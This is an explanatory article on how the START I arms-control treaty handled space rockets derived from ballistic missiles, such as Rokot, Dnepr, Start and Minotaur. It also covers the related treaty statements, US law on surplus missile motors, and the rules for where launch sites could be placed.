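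The Strategic Target System (STARS) was an American research booster that used the first two stages of the Polaris A-3 SLBM and added a third. In the Twenty-ninth Agreed Statement, the parties agreed that STARS was not a Polaris A-3, because it had a different number of stages. They treated it as a research booster under the INF Treaty, and none of START I's provisions applied to it. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, the INF Treaty did not restrict encrypted telemetry from such boosters.

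This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the treatment of Start four years later. Start was still treated as an SS-25 despite having two added stages, while a single added stage had been enough to take STARS out of the treaty. The military difference between the original missiles is a better explanation, since Russia still had SS-25s in service, with launchers ready to fire them, whereas the Polaris A-3 was obsolete. The wording of the 1995 rule would not have covered STARS in any case, because Annex F contained data on existing and retired types but not on former types such as the Polaris A-3.

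Pegasus is an American space rocket launched from an aircraft in flight. START I banned air-launched ballistic missiles with a range of more than 600 kilometers, so the Soviet side had some reason to ask about it. On January 7, 1991, the United States stated in writing that Pegasus used newly designed and newly made stages. It was therefore neither a "weapon-delivery vehicle" nor a "ballistic missile" under the treaty, and the Soviet side accepted this.

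The United States argued that nobody had tested or deployed a Pegasus as a weapon. That was what mattered under START I's definition, whether or not the rocket could carry a weapon.

### Trucks, ships and aircraft

The parties also planned for space rockets that neither side had yet built. START I's Nineteenth Agreed Statement conditionally allowed mobile launchers built specially for space rockets. A country could raise its plans in the JCIC, but it did not need the other side's consent. The other side could complain if it thought the launchers broke the conditions.

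This permission did not cover converted boosters, because a launcher under the Nineteenth Agreed Statement could not contain an ICBM or SLBM. The treaty treated a Start rocket as an SS-25, so a truck carrying one counted as a mobile ICBM launcher. At a space launch facility, the truck was subject to the caps in Article IV(4).

START I was stricter about launching old missiles from ships and aircraft. It banned long-range ballistic missiles on surface ships and on aircraft, whatever their payload, in provisions that came largely from SALT II. In the Thirtieth Agreed Statement, the parties said only that they did "not exclude the possibility" of satellite launches from ships and from aircraft other than current or former heavy bombers. Until they agreed to allow such launches and then settled the procedures in the JCIC, a launch would break the treaty. The statement allowed them to lift the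 ban for this purpose without formally amending the treaty.

An aircraft could thus release a Pegasus without any special agreement, but not a Minuteman carrying the same satellite.

| Space rocket | Treatment under START I | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Counted as an SS-25 | Contained the first stage of a listed ICBM |
| New first stage with ICBM upper stages | Outside the treaty | Contained no first stage from a missile |
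| Titan II and SS-9 | Outside the treaty | Not on the lists of existing and former types |
| STARS | Outside the treaty | Specific agreement, based on its number of stages |
| Pegasus | Outside the treaty | Newly built and never tested or deployed as a weapon |
| Purpose-built rocket on a mobile launcher | Allowed under conditions | Had to look different from missile hardware |
| ICBM or SLBM launched from a ship or aircraft | Banned unless the parties agreed | Resembled a banned way of basing missiles |

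### Hardware or declared purpose

If START I had judged rockets by their purpose, as SALT II judged launchers, Russia could have declared 100 surplus SS-25s to be space rockets and freed them from the treaty's restrictions on spare missiles. The United States would have had to argue about Russia's plans. Under the first-stage rule, they remained SS-25s wherever they were and whatever Russia intended to do with them, so both sides could settle most disputes by examining the hardware.

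An inspector could not have told the first stages of the Minuteman II and Minuteman III apart by length alone, because the United States declared the same length for both, 6.5 meters without nozzles. The difference could matter because START I let a country keep more missiles at a launch site if their type was retired. This may be one reason Joint Statement 31 required the owner to name the missile that had supplied the first stage.

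The rule also treated similar rockets differently. A Titan II could carry a warhead between continents just as an SS-25 could, but none of the limits on the Start rocket applied to it. This difference is easier to justify by the risk of breakout than by the rockets themselves. Spare Titan IIs could not quickly rejoin U.S. nuclear forces because the United States had no working silos for them, whereas spare SS-25s could quickly rejoin Russia's forces if it had mobile launchers for them.

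The largest gap in START I was that it put no numerical limit on new production of purpose-built space rockets like Pegasus, or of rockets that combined a new first stage with old ICBM upper stages. A country with a large space industry could build many boosters powerful enough to deliver warheads, and none would count toward the treaty's limits. A rule based on purpose could in theory cover a booster that its owner secretly meant as a weapon, but only if the other side could discover that intent.

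START I covered part of this gap with a rule about how rockets were used. A single flight with a reentry vehicle could make a space rocket count as a new type of ICBM, and the other side had a fair chance of detecting that flight. Until then, a new booster counted as a space rocket even if its owner had military plans for it. This risk was tolerable because both countries had thousands of tested warheads on tested missiles and little reason to rely on an untested rocket in a nuclear war. The risk would be greater with a country that had no long-range missiles, because even a few unreliable ones would be a large gain for it.

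## Converted missiles in service, from Rokot and Dnepr to Minotaur

START I limited the number of converted missiles kept at a launch site, but not the number launched. Russia used this freedom more than the United States did. It put satellites into orbit on four types of missile and tried a fifth, while the American Minotaur rockets were built from two.

| Rocket | Source missile | Payload to low orbit | Years of flights | Flights | Failures |
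|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rokot | SS-19 | about 2,000 kg | 1990–2019 | 34 | 2, plus one partial |
| Strela | SS-19 | about 1,500 kg | 2003–2014 | 3 | 0 |
| Dnepr | SS-18 | up to 3,700 kg | 1999–2015 | 22 | 1 |
| Start and Start-1 | SS-25 | about 500 kg | 1993–2006 | 7 | 1 |
| Shtil | SS-N-23 (an SLBM) | under 200 kg | 1998–2006 | 2 | 0 |
| Minotaur I | Minuteman II | about 500 kg | from 2000 | 12 | 0 |
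| Minotaur IV | Peacekeeper | up to about 2,000 kg | from 2010 | 6 | 0 |

Rokot's total includes two suborbital tests. The Minotaur totals cover only satellite launches, up to April 2025.

### Rokot, Strela and the smaller Russian rockets

The SS-19 was a two-stage, liquid-fueled ICBM with six warheads. To make Rokot, engineers at the Khrunichev center in Moscow kept both stages and replaced the warhead section with a new upper stage called Briz. Briz could restart its engine in space, which let it carry satellites to higher orbits. Eurockot, a German-Russian company, sold Rokot flights to foreign customers, and the Russian government used the rocket for its own satellites. The US Government Accountability Office's *Surplus Missile Motors* (2017) lists a price of $41.8 million per launch.

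Rokot first reached orbit in December 1994. In October 2005 a Rokot launch failed and destroyed CryoSat-1, a European satellite for measuring polar ice, because an error in the flight software kept the second stage from shutting down on command. The replacement satellite flew in 2010 on a Dnepr, according to RussianSpaceWeb, a site on the history of Russian spaceflight. In 2011 another Rokot left a Russian mapping satellite in the wrong orbit.

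Rokot last flew in December 2019. Its control system came from Khartron, a company in Kharkiv, Ukraine, and the conflict that began in 2014 cut Russia off from this supplier. Khrunichev proposed a successor, Rokot-M, with a Russian control system.

Strela kept even more of the SS-19. Its designers reused the small propulsion unit that had steered the missile's warheads toward separate targets, so the rocket needed no new upper stage. Strela carried a dummy payload in 2003 and radar satellites in 2013 and 2014.

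Start-1 added a fourth stage to the three solid-fueled stages of the SS-25. It flew six times without a failure, and its customers included Swedish, Israeli and American satellite owners. The five-stage Start, whose split canister had led to the packaging ruling of 1995, flew only once, in March of that year, and failed.

Russia also launched two types of SLBM from submerged submarines. In July 1998 a Shtil carried two small German satellites into orbit from the Barents Sea, and in 2006 another launched a Russian research satellite. Volna, a converted SS-N-18, mostly flew suborbital experiments. Its one attempt to reach orbit, with a privately funded solar sail in June 2005, failed when the first stage shut down early.

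### How little Dnepr changed

Dnepr was the largest of these rockets and the closest to its original missile, the SS-18. Russia and Ukraine set up the International Space Company Kosmotras in 1997 to run the program. The missile had been designed by Ukrainian engineers and built in a Ukrainian factory, so neither country could easily have run the program alone.

According to ISC Kosmotras' *Dnepr SLS User's Guide* (2001), Dnepr's first two stages were unmodified SS-18 stages. The third stage received new flight software and electrical connections to the satellite. Most satellites flew under the missile's own nose fairing, the shell that protects the payload on the way up. The main new parts were an adapter to hold the satellites and a shield against engine exhaust.

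The satellites on Dnepr needed a shield because the third stage's exhaust streamed past them. This stage, which had released warheads one after another on the missile, turned around after leaving the second stage and pulled the satellites along. To release them, it throttled back its engine and drew away.

The masses in the company's guide show why engineers had to add so little. With a two-ton satellite on board, the rocket weighs 208.9 tons at liftoff, and its first stage burns 147.9 tons of propellant. What remains after the first stage drops away weighs 47.4 tons, of which the second stage burns 36.7 tons. With exhaust speeds of roughly 3,100 and 3,300 meters per second, the two stages add

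3,100 × ln(208.9/61.0) + 3,300 × ln(47.4/10.7) ≈ 8,700 meters per second

before losses. Gravity and air resistance typically take away about 1,500 of this, which leaves the payload somewhat short of the 7,800 meters per second it needs for a low orbit. The third stage can add about 1,100 more.

RussianSpaceWeb also describes an early proposal to send emergency supplies on converted SS-18s. A rocket would have delivered up to three tons to a disaster site as far as 20,000 kilometers away in less than an hour, with an accuracy of one or two kilometers. Nobody built the system. It would have been an odd case under START I because the cargo would have to survive reentry and land near a target, yet a container for relief supplies was not a "reentry vehicle" under the treaty.

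### Dnepr's flights and its end

The first Dnepr carried a British satellite into orbit in April 1999. Over the next 16 years the rocket flew for customers in more than a dozen countries, often carrying many small satellites at once. Its only failure, in July 2006, destroyed 18 satellites.

The investigation found that damaged insulation had let fuel overheat in a pipe feeding the first stage's steering system, according to *Russian-Ukrainian Dnepr Program's Opportunities For Commercial Space Projects* (Uzhinsky, 2007). The rocket detected the emergency after 70 seconds, and its engines shut down about four seconds later. The commission blamed a probable departure from manufacturing instructions and found no fault due to the missile's age. It recommended inspecting the insulation on every SS-18 built before December 1984 that was to carry satellites. Engineers planned to test the inspection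 procedure at Surovatikha, a base where Russia dismantled ICBMs.

Money was a more persistent problem than reliability. The second flight, in September 2000, carried five satellites weighing 138 kilograms in total. At the $10,000 per kilogram that Kosmotras charged, according to RussianSpaceWeb, they would have brought in about $1.4 million, while a whole rocket usually sold for around $8 million. The company needed government subsidies. It then lost many potential customers in a telecommunications downturn, and the third flight slipped from 2001 to late 2002. American customers also needed export licenses to ship their satellites to the launch site. One US company had trouble getting a license for a lunar probe, and a Ukrainian-built mockup flew instead.

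By 2012, Russian media were reporting that the cost of refurbishing the missiles was using up the profits. The Russian defense ministry concluded that the program was unprofitable and, because the rocket burned toxic propellants, environmentally unsafe. But in December 2013 the commander of Russia's missile forces said his forces were ready to launch Russian satellites on more SS-18s because other Russian rockets had been unreliable (The Moscow Times, *More Ballistic Missiles Could be Converted for Commercial Use*, 2013).

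The Dnepr program ended for political reasons. Russia seized Crimea in March 2014, but Russian and Ukrainian teams still launched two Dneprs together that year. The Moscow Times (2015) reported that the Russian space agency suspended the program in February 2015. One more Dnepr launched a South Korean satellite that March, and the remaining customers moved to other rockets.

### From alert duty to orbit

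On July 29, 2009, an SS-18 missile carried six satellites into orbit for owners in the United Arab Emirates, Spain, Britain and the United States. The missile had left the factory in 1984. Russia's missile forces kept it in service until 2008, a spokesman told the news agency Interfax.

A retired missile first went to a military arsenal, where maintenance could take up to two years. The defense ministry selected missiles for conversion, stored them and carried out the launches, while Kosmotras found the customers. A missile from 1984 would normally have needed the insulation check introduced after the 2006 accident.

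Kosmotras's guide describes the usual steps at Baikonur, the launch site in Kazakhstan from which this rocket flew. Crews lowered the canister holding the first two stages into a silo. They fitted the third stage with radio equipment for telemetry, fueled it and joined it to the rest of the rocket inside the silo. They then tested the electrical connections with a stand-in for the payload and fueled the two lower stages. The work took about three weeks.

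Meanwhile the satellites arrived by air or rail at least 20 days before launch. Technicians tested them in a clean room, mounted them on the adapter and closed the fairing around them. A special truck took this front section to the silo and lowered it onto the rocket. Driving it there and attaching it each took no more than three hours, and the launch followed within six days.

Ninety minutes before liftoff, crews opened the silo door. At the launch command, a black powder charge produced gas that pushed the rocket out of its canister to a height of about 20 meters, where the first-stage engines ignited. The missile left its silo the same way when it was a weapon. On the 2009 flight, the satellites were due to separate about 15 minutes after liftoff.

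The timetable matters for breakout risk because crews could also reverse these steps. ISC Kosmotras told customers that a fueled rocket could stay in its silo throughout its operational life, and that crews could remove the front section if a launch was postponed. They did so in early 2010, when engineers worried that CryoSat-2's rocket might not have enough reserve fuel. The satellite went back to a processing building and launched about six weeks late.

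A crew could remove a satellite from a Dnepr and mount another front section in hours or days. If the warheads and their fittings were ready, the rocket itself would have caused little delay.

The rocket launched in September 2000 had gone from alert duty to orbit even faster. Kosmotras had replaced the original rocket after technical problems stopped two launch attempts in August. The replacement dated from 1979 and had been on combat duty until 2000, so its conversion took less than nine months.

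### Launching as a way of disposing of missiles

Launching a missile permanently removed it from START I's count. The treaty let Russia keep the SS-18s from the silos it destroyed, but launching them was one way to avoid paying to store or dismantle them.

START II, which the two presidents signed in January 1993, would have made disposal compulsory. The treaty, which appears online as Interkomitet's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, banned all land-based missiles with more than one warhead. It also required Russia to eliminate all its heavy ICBMs, in practice the SS-18, by January 1, 2003, including those in storage. Article II(6) allowed Russia to eliminate them either by dismantling them or "by using such missiles for delivering objects into the upper atmosphere or space."

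The two methods had very different procedures. To dismantle an SS-18, Russia had to give 30 days' notice, remove the warheads, drain the propellant and separate the stages. American inspectors would then confirm the type and number of the missiles and watch their destruction. For a space launch, Russia only had to give the minimum 24 hours' notice required by a 1988 agreement on missile launches. The difference is reasonable, since the launch destroyed the missile and American satellites could detect it.

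START II would also have ended the Dnepr program, which used the SS-18 heavy ICBM. After the treaty's deadline, Russia could not have owned any heavy ICBMs, even for launching satellites. It would also have had to destroy their silos at space launch facilities, because the treaty allowed up to 90 silos to be converted for smaller missiles, but only elsewhere. Rokot and Strela, which used the lighter SS-19, could have continued because the treaty made an exception for launchers of lighter multiple-warhead missiles at space launch facilities.

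Article II(8) forbade either country to transfer heavy ICBMs to anyone else, which kept either from meeting its limits by giving its missiles away. The ban applied provisionally from the day of signature, before any of the treaty's other obligations.

The parties later agreed to move the deadline to 2007, and the Russian parliament ratified the treaty in April 2000, according to Massimo's *START II*, an introduction written for the Italian institute Archivio Disarmo. The treaty never took effect, and Russia declared itself no longer bound by it in June 2002, a day after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. START II would have prohibited the 12 flights that Dnepr made after 2007.

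### Many missiles, few launches

At least 162 of the Soviet Union's 308 SS-18s were the version that became Dnepr, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *R-36M UTTKh (R-36MU) ICBM*. Kosmotras reported in 2001 that about 150 missiles were available for conversion. The European Space Agency's *Dnepr Launch Vehicle* (2004) put the number at more than 115.

Only 22 of the 150 flew, or about 15 percent. The company estimated that it could launch up to 25 rockets a year from one to three silos with a single shift of workers, which would have used up the whole stock in six years. It averaged about 1.4 launches a year, a rate at which the stock would have lasted more than a century.

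This shortfall arose because Kosmotras had too few customers, not because of START I's caps. In 2007 the company still projected only two to four launches a year.

The Soviet Union had 300 of the improved SS-19s when it signed START I, according to the Federation of American Scientists page *UR-100N / SS-19 STILLETO*. Rokot and Strela together flew 37 times, using about one missile for every eight in that force. Space launch therefore disposed of some missiles, but a government that had to eliminate hundreds by a fixed date would still have had to dismantle most of them.

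### Minotaur and the American stockpile

The American Minotaur rockets contain more new hardware than the Dnepr. Minotaur I uses the first two stages of the Minuteman II, with two or three new solid-fuel motors on top. Minotaur IV uses three stages of the Peacekeeper, a ten-warhead ICBM, with one or two new motors. The manufacturer also supplies a new control section and fairing. Under START I's first-stage rule, both Minotaur and Dnepr were still treated as the missiles they came from.

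The Air Force owns the old motors and stores them in bunkers in Arizona and Utah. It test-fires some to see how they are aging and refurbishes the ones it selects for launch. Nonproliferation rules require it to keep control of them at all times. In 2017 it had about 720 surplus motors and was spending about $17 million a year on them, according to GAO.

Few retired US missile motors were used for space launches. Between 2000 and August 2017, the government launched 11 Minotaur Is, three Minotaur IVs and one Minotaur V, which carried a NASA lunar mission in 2013. The Minotaur I flights used 22 Minuteman II motors. Since 2011 alone, the Air Force had destroyed 369 motors of that type, almost 17 times as many. It burned some on test stands, blew up others, and paid contractors to remove the propellant from the rest.

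Launching was a poor way to dispose of missile motors, judging by GAO's figures. Preparing three Peacekeeper motors for a flight cost the Air Force about $8.5 million, while destroying them cost about $317,000. A launch also saved little on storage. The Air Force stored similar motors together in groups of six or more and could close a bunker only after using every motor in it, so emptying a bunker of six first-stage motors took six launches. GAO put the combined saving on storage and disposal at $183,000 per Peacekeeper launch, about 2 percent of the cost of preparing the motors.

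The Minotaur IV flew again in August 2017 and July 2020, and a Minotaur I flew in June 2021. In April 2025, a Minotaur IV carried satellites for the National Reconnaissance Office, the US agency that operates spy satellites.

### A law to protect commercial launch companies

The US government could have launched far more converted missiles under START I than it did. It held back partly to protect American companies that were building new rockets. A 1994 presidential policy generally barred using surplus ICBM motors for space launch unless certain conditions were met, and Congress wrote similar limits into the Commercial Space Act of 1998.

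The current rule is in the U.S. Code's *Use of excess intercontinental ballistic missiles*, which the Government Publishing Office issued again in April 2026. The federal government may not convert a surplus ICBM into a space rocket or transfer it to anyone else, except for the government's own launches. An agency that wants to use one must certify to four congressional committees, at least 30 days before the conversion, that:

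- the missile would save the government money compared with an American commercial launch
- it meets the mission's requirements for performance, schedule and risk
- its use is consistent with US international obligations
- the secretary of defense or a designated official approves

The secretary of defense can waive the 30-day wait for an immediate national security need.

These conditions restrict the customer and the purpose of each flight, whereas START I mostly did not restrict either. Launching a commercial satellite on a converted American missile was lawful under the treaty but not under American law. The satellite's owner could use a converted Soviet missile instead, with an export license. The American company Bigelow Aerospace, for example, launched two inflatable test modules on Dneprs in 2006 and 2007. Thiokol, an American rocket-motor maker, helped market Dnepr, and Uzhinsky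 presented the program in 2007 on behalf of ATK, which had bought Thiokol.

### The dispute over selling the motors

By 2016 ATK had merged into Orbital ATK, the only American supplier of Minotaurs. The company was pressing Congress to lift the ban on commercial use, according to a Reuters report quoted in NASA Watch's *Why Not Use Old Missiles To Launch New Satellites?*. Companies that had invested millions of dollars in possible rivals were concerned. Congress asked GAO to study the question.

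Supporters of selling pointed to a gap in the American market. In 2017 the only American commercial rocket dedicated to small satellites was Pegasus, which cost about $40 million to launch up to 450 kilograms. That is almost $89,000 per kilogram, compared with about $9,000 for a full Dnepr. The US Department of Defense counted about 100 American-made payloads that had flown on foreign rockets since 2006 but could have used an American one. Supporters also argued that more Minotaur launches would give military crews practice and create some demand for new upper-stage motors.

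This evidence is weaker than it looks. About 90 percent of the 100 payloads weighed 150 kilograms or less, so many had probably shared a rocket with others, and it is unclear how many Minotaurs they would have filled. The benefit to motor makers would also have been small. A Minotaur IV's new upper stage holds about 1,700 pounds of propellant, while each of the Space Shuttle's two boosters held about 1.1 million pounds.

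Opponents argued that cheap government motors would undercut companies developing new rockets and deter their investors. Commercial space start-ups had raised about $13.3 billion from 2000 through 2015, a fifth of it in 2015. Of 16 companies and other interested parties that answered an Air Force inquiry, 12 opposed commercial use, three supported it and one was neutral.

Much of the disagreement was about price. Crane (2016) had already examined ways to value the motors in *Valuation Methodologies for Rocket Motors from Excess Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that advises the government. GAO calculated that the Air Force would break even by selling three Peacekeeper motors for $8.36 million and two Minuteman II motors for $3.96 million. These figures excluded what the government originally paid to develop and build the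 motors.

One respondent proposed $1.3 million for a Peacekeeper set, arguing that the Air Force would otherwise have to pay to store and destroy the motors. Another proposed $11.2 million for the first-stage motor alone, because a comparable new motor cost that much. GAO's break-even price for all three motors was lower than that. Commerce Department officials warned that a price below the government's costs could count as a subsidy and violate trade rules.

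Commercial sales would not have used up the stored motors much sooner either. GAO estimated that government launches and disposal would use up the Minuteman II motors in nine or ten years, and that with commercial launches added it would take nine. The Peacekeeper motors would last 13 to 22 years without commercial launches and 11 to 13 years with them. GAO made no recommendation. SpaceNews reported that both sides found support for their arguments in the GAO study, and Congress left the ban in place.

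### Military uses of the same rockets

Some converted boosters have served weapons programs without returning to alert duty. In 2010 and 2011 a version of Minotaur IV launched two experimental hypersonic gliders for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In July 2022 a Minotaur II+, which uses Minuteman II motors, exploded about 11 seconds after liftoff from California while carrying a test version of a reentry vehicle for Sentinel, the next American ICBM. Under START I, a converted booster would have lost its exemption from the rules on new missile types if it had flown with a reentry vehicle.

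Satellite launches can help the military too. Dnepr's first two stages were ordinary SS-18 stages, so each flight tested how well missiles of that age still worked. Kosmotras counted commercial and military flights together in the SS-18's reliability record.

Russia also found a new military use for the SS-19. On December 27, 2019, Moscow time, it launched the last Rokot and put into service its first Avangard, a nuclear-armed hypersonic glider that an SS-19 carries to high speed. The missiles for Avangard reportedly came from storage, including a batch acquired from Ukraine, and not from rockets already fitted for satellites. Still, Russia could have put an Avangard on any SS-19 it had set aside for space launch but not yet flown.

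## Space launches from former, active and foreign sites

Dnepr, Russia's largest converted booster, flew from silos, which are expensive to dig. Old missile bases already had silos, railway lines, power and housing, so they were attractive sites for launching satellites. But a space rocket at such a base could easily be turned back into a weapon, so START I restricted where a country could put its space launch facilities.

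The START I treaty text set two rules on where space launch facilities could be. Article IV(4)(a) barred them from overlapping an ICBM base. Article IV(11)(c) required them to be at least 100 kilometers from any base for silo or rail-mobile ICBMs, and from any deployment area, the tract of land in which truck-mounted missiles could move. The distance rule made the overlap rule almost redundant.

The distance probably made cheating slower and easier to see. A heavy transporter averaging 25 kilometers an hour needs four hours to cover 100 kilometers, on roads that satellites can watch. START I also required factories, repair shops and storage sites for a missile type to be at least 100 kilometers from silo bases for that type. The rule for space launch facilities was stricter because it applied regardless of missile type. A site that launched only SS-25s still had to be at least 100 kilometers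 from an SS-18 base, although an SS-18 silo could not fire an SS-25 without conversion.

The location rules, unlike the caps on facilities and launchers, do not contain the words "unless otherwise agreed". The negotiators wrote exceptions to other distance rules into the agreed statements, site by site. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, two existing Soviet storage sites could be as close as 20 kilometers to a deployment area. An existing training facility could also stay close to the test range at Plesetsk, in northern Russia.

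### Closing a base to keep a few silos

A country could turn part of an old missile base into a space launch facility, but only after closing the whole base. The Twenty-sixth Agreed Statement, in the text hosted by FAS (the Federation of American Scientists), required the owner to:

1. remove all the base's missiles and support equipment
2. destroy every silo and every fixed shelter for mobile missiles, except in the part it wanted to keep
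3. end all missile activity at the base permanently
4. admit inspectors for a close-out inspection, to confirm that it had eliminated the base

The owner could then declare the remaining part a space launch facility and bring missiles back as space rockets. The caps on launchers and the required 100-kilometer distance from any other base still applied, and the owner could never reopen the old base.

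Suppose a base has 50 silos with SS-19s, which carry six warheads each, and its owner wants to keep five silos for launching satellites. The owner has to remove all 50 missiles, including those in the five silos it keeps, and destroy the other 45 silos. Its treaty totals fall by 50 missiles and 300 warheads. It can then bring back five missiles that do not count toward those totals. If it later armed them, it would regain 30 warheads, a tenth of what it gave up.

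The order of the steps mattered because inspectors could not enter a space launch facility. The close-out inspection let them check the base one last time, when the remaining silos should have been empty.

Under a special rule for the SS-18, the Soviet Union could not use this procedure to keep any of the 154 silos it had to destroy. Otherwise it might have counted up to ten silos as destroyed while leaving them in working order. According to the US commentary, it could convert some of the other 154 silos, which it was allowed to keep, but only if it eliminated all the remaining SS-18 silos at the same base. It would have had to give up dozens of its most powerful missiles to gain a few silos for launching satellites.

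### Svobodny

The breakup of the Soviet Union left its main space center, Baikonur, in Kazakhstan, and Russia wanted a backup on its own territory. In 1993 a military commission chose Svobodny from three sites in the Russian Far East, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Origin of the Vostochny (formerly Svobodny) launch site*. The Soviet Union had built a missile base there in 1968, with up to 100 silos, and used coal mining as a cover story. Russia shut the base in late 1993, and President Boris Yeltsin declared it a cosmodrome on March 1, 1996. Planners wanted to reuse five or six of the silos for Rokot and Strela, the two space rockets based on the SS-19.

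Accounts differ on which missile the base held. Furniss, reporting on Yeltsin's decree in Flight International, wrote that the silos were built for the SS-11, an older and lighter ICBM. RussianSpaceWeb names a version of the SS-19. The SS-11 fits better with a base from 1968, since the SS-19 entered service only in the 1970s. On either account the base had no SS-18s, so the special rule for SS-18 silos did not affect it.

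The plan was compatible with the Twenty-sixth Agreed Statement, since the missile division had disbanded and five or six silos were well within the cap of ten. But neither RussianSpaceWeb nor FAS's *Svobodny* mentions a close-out inspection or a declaration under START I, so it is unclear whether Russia took the required steps. The base had also closed about a year before the treaty took effect.

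Russia may have had another option. In October 1994 the treaty's commission, the JCIC, agreed that a country could change the function of a declared site without this counting as elimination, and that no close-out inspection was needed (Joint Statement 17, in the US State Department's *JCIC Joint Statements*). This looks like a way around the Twenty-sixth Agreed Statement, but the cap on launchers would have limited its use. No more than ten silos were allowed at space launch facilities, so a country would have had to destroy most of the silos at a base with dozens before converting the whole base.

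Nobody launched a satellite from the silos at Svobodny. The Russian government had little money to convert them. The first rocket to fly from the site was a Start-1, launched from a mobile launcher in 1997, as Aviation Week's *Territorial launch site opened in Far East* reported. The launch went ahead despite safety objections from Yakutia, the Russian republic under the flight path.

Svobodny hosted only five launches, the last in April 2006. RussianSpaceWeb cites a newspaper report that one commercial launch would bring in about 7.5 million rubles, while maintaining the site would cost the government 177 million. Russia closed Svobodny in February 2007 and decided that November to build a new cosmodrome, Vostochny, in the same region.

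### One visit to Nenoksa

Russia tests submarine-launched missiles at Nenoksa, a range on the White Sea coast. Russia removed part of the range from its declared boundary and listed that part as a separate space launch facility, which closed it to routine inspection.

Removing land from a declared site normally ended inspections there. The US State Department's *JCIC Joint Statements ("S" Series)* records boundary changes at other sites where the parties agreed that inspectors could not enter the excluded land unless it lay inside another site open to inspection. The new map of Nenoksa was dated December 5, 1994, the day START I took effect, so US inspectors had probably never checked the land that Russia removed.

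The United States did not formally accept the map until March 8, 2000, more than five years later. According to the US Department of Defense's *Unclassified Annex to the Statement by the United States Representative* (2000), Russia would allow American inspectors into the removed land once, during their next routine inspection of the test range. After that, the land would be as closed to them as any other space launch facility.

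A single visit could show that the site contained no undeclared missiles or launchers that day, but Russia could still bring some in later. The close-out inspection at a former missile base had the same limitation. In both cases, the other side could inspect only once and then had to rely on declarations and satellites.

At the same JCIC session, the parties clarified how to change the function of part of a site. The owner had to remove that part from the old site's map and declare it either a new site or part of another existing one. The declaration had to come before the map change or at the same time, so that the land would never fall outside the treaty's database.

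This kind of division was possible because the 100-kilometer rule did not apply between space launch facilities and test ranges. At Plesetsk, for example, Russia declared a test range, a training facility for mobile missiles and a space launch facility, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Plesetsk Cosmodrome*. Inspectors could therefore have broad rights at one facility but none just across its boundary.

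### Dombarovsky, an active missile base

In July 2006 a Dnepr carried a satellite into orbit from Dombarovsky, an SS-18 base near the town of Yasny in southern Russia. Unlike Svobodny, this base was still in service. It had 52 active silos in July 2004, spread over roughly 150 by 130 kilometers. Two more Dneprs flew from there before START I expired in December 2009.

Outside observers had noticed the conflict with the treaty when Russia's plans became public. START I defined a silo base as an area containing one or more groups of silos and their maintenance facility, so it was hard to describe a silo in the middle of that area as lying outside the base. Russia might still have argued that the space launch facility did not "overlap" the base, because such a facility could be as small as one silo.

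Russia could perhaps have redrawn the boundary to exclude a group of silos at the edge, as it had done with the land at Nenoksa. That would have removed the overlap, but the excluded silos would still have been much less than 100 kilometers from the rest of the base. Russia also could not use the Twenty-sixth Agreed Statement without closing the whole base.

One suggestion at the time was that Russia could leave the site undeclared. START I defined a space launch facility as a "specified" site, meaning one its owner had listed. If Russia did not list the silo, neither location rule would apply to it. The treaty did not clearly ban satellite launches from an ordinary missile base. Article V(10) restricted the launchers from which a country could flight-test retired and former types of missile, but the SS-18 was neither.

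The silo would still count toward the treaty's central limits like any other SS-18 silo, even when empty, because the exemption in the US State Department's *Definitions Annex* covered only silos at space launch facilities. By 2006 Russia was so far below these limits that this was only a small disadvantage.

The United States would have gained better access than at a declared site. Inspectors checking reentry vehicles at the base might in principle have chosen a missile that was carrying a satellite. According to the US State Department's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995), Russia had affirmed in December 1995 that if it declared an object not to be a reentry vehicle, its escorts must satisfy inspectors that this was true.

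An undeclared site also had disadvantages for both sides. Russia would have had to fit any spare SS-18s waiting for a satellite launch within the base's normal allowance of two or four spare missiles. The United States would have lost the ban on flight-testing missiles with reentry vehicles, which applied only at space launch facilities.

The public record does not show how the parties settled the matter. The titles of the JCIC agreements published by the US Department of Defense mention neither Dombarovsky nor a change to the distance rule. The parties may have reached an unpublished understanding, since they kept classified some JCIC documents, including site maps. The simplest explanation that fits the treaty text is that Russia left the site undeclared, but there is no public confirmation of this.

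If this explanation is right, Russia needed an exemption only to keep the silo out of its totals, not to launch satellites. Keeping the silo out would have mattered little, because Russia was well below the limits.

### Launch sites in other countries

START I banned countries from basing strategic missiles outside their own territory. It also banned transferring them to other states, except under existing arrangements such as American missile sales to Britain. Russia still had a practical reason to launch such missiles from abroad. According to NTI's *Baikonur Cosmodrome*, a few former missile silos at Baikonur, which Russia rented from Kazakhstan, were used to launch satellites.

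In Joint Statement 21 (1995), which also contains the first-stage rule, the parties agreed that a country could move converted boosters to a space launch facility abroad. The boosters would not count as "based" there, so the move would not break the ban on foreign basing. The country had to keep ownership and control of the boosters, their launchers and their support equipment, which meant it could not use a commercial launch as cover for giving another government an ICBM.

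In Joint Statement 32, of July 1999, the parties added rules for closing such a site. Before closing it, the country had to take home the launchers, support equipment and launch canisters it had brought. This requirement covered mobile launchers but not silos that were already there. The country could refurbish and reuse the canisters once they were home.

The country that owned the missiles could also destroy canisters and support equipment at the foreign site if necessary. Its own personnel had to do the work in the open, where satellites could see the canisters throughout and the remains until they left. The country had to take the remains home. These precautions make sense because START I treated an ICBM canister as containing a missile until the owner had launched the missile or removed it for elimination. An empty canister left abroad could also have given another country useful information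 about missile technology.

The other parties were to receive at least five days' notice before any of this equipment left the foreign site. A separate statement in the US Department of Defense's *Unclassified Annex to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1999) extended this requirement to rockets that had to return unlaunched. The notice would give the type of rocket, the date, the means of transport and the destination.

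In March 2000 the parties added a step before a foreign site opened. Each made a matching statement that it intended to consult the others at least 120 days before declaring the site. It would tell them:

- the site's name and location
- the planned date of declaration and expected period of use
- the types of missile it planned to send there

The country also intended to reach an agreement with the host government to protect its ownership and control, and to have its own personnel operate the rockets and launchers.

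Since inspectors could not visit the site, the country had to give its location precisely enough for monitoring by satellite. It would name up to four reference points and keep its rockets, launchers and related equipment within five kilometers of one of them, or give separate coordinates. Four circles of that size cover at most 314 square kilometers, a manageable area for analysts to search in satellite photographs.

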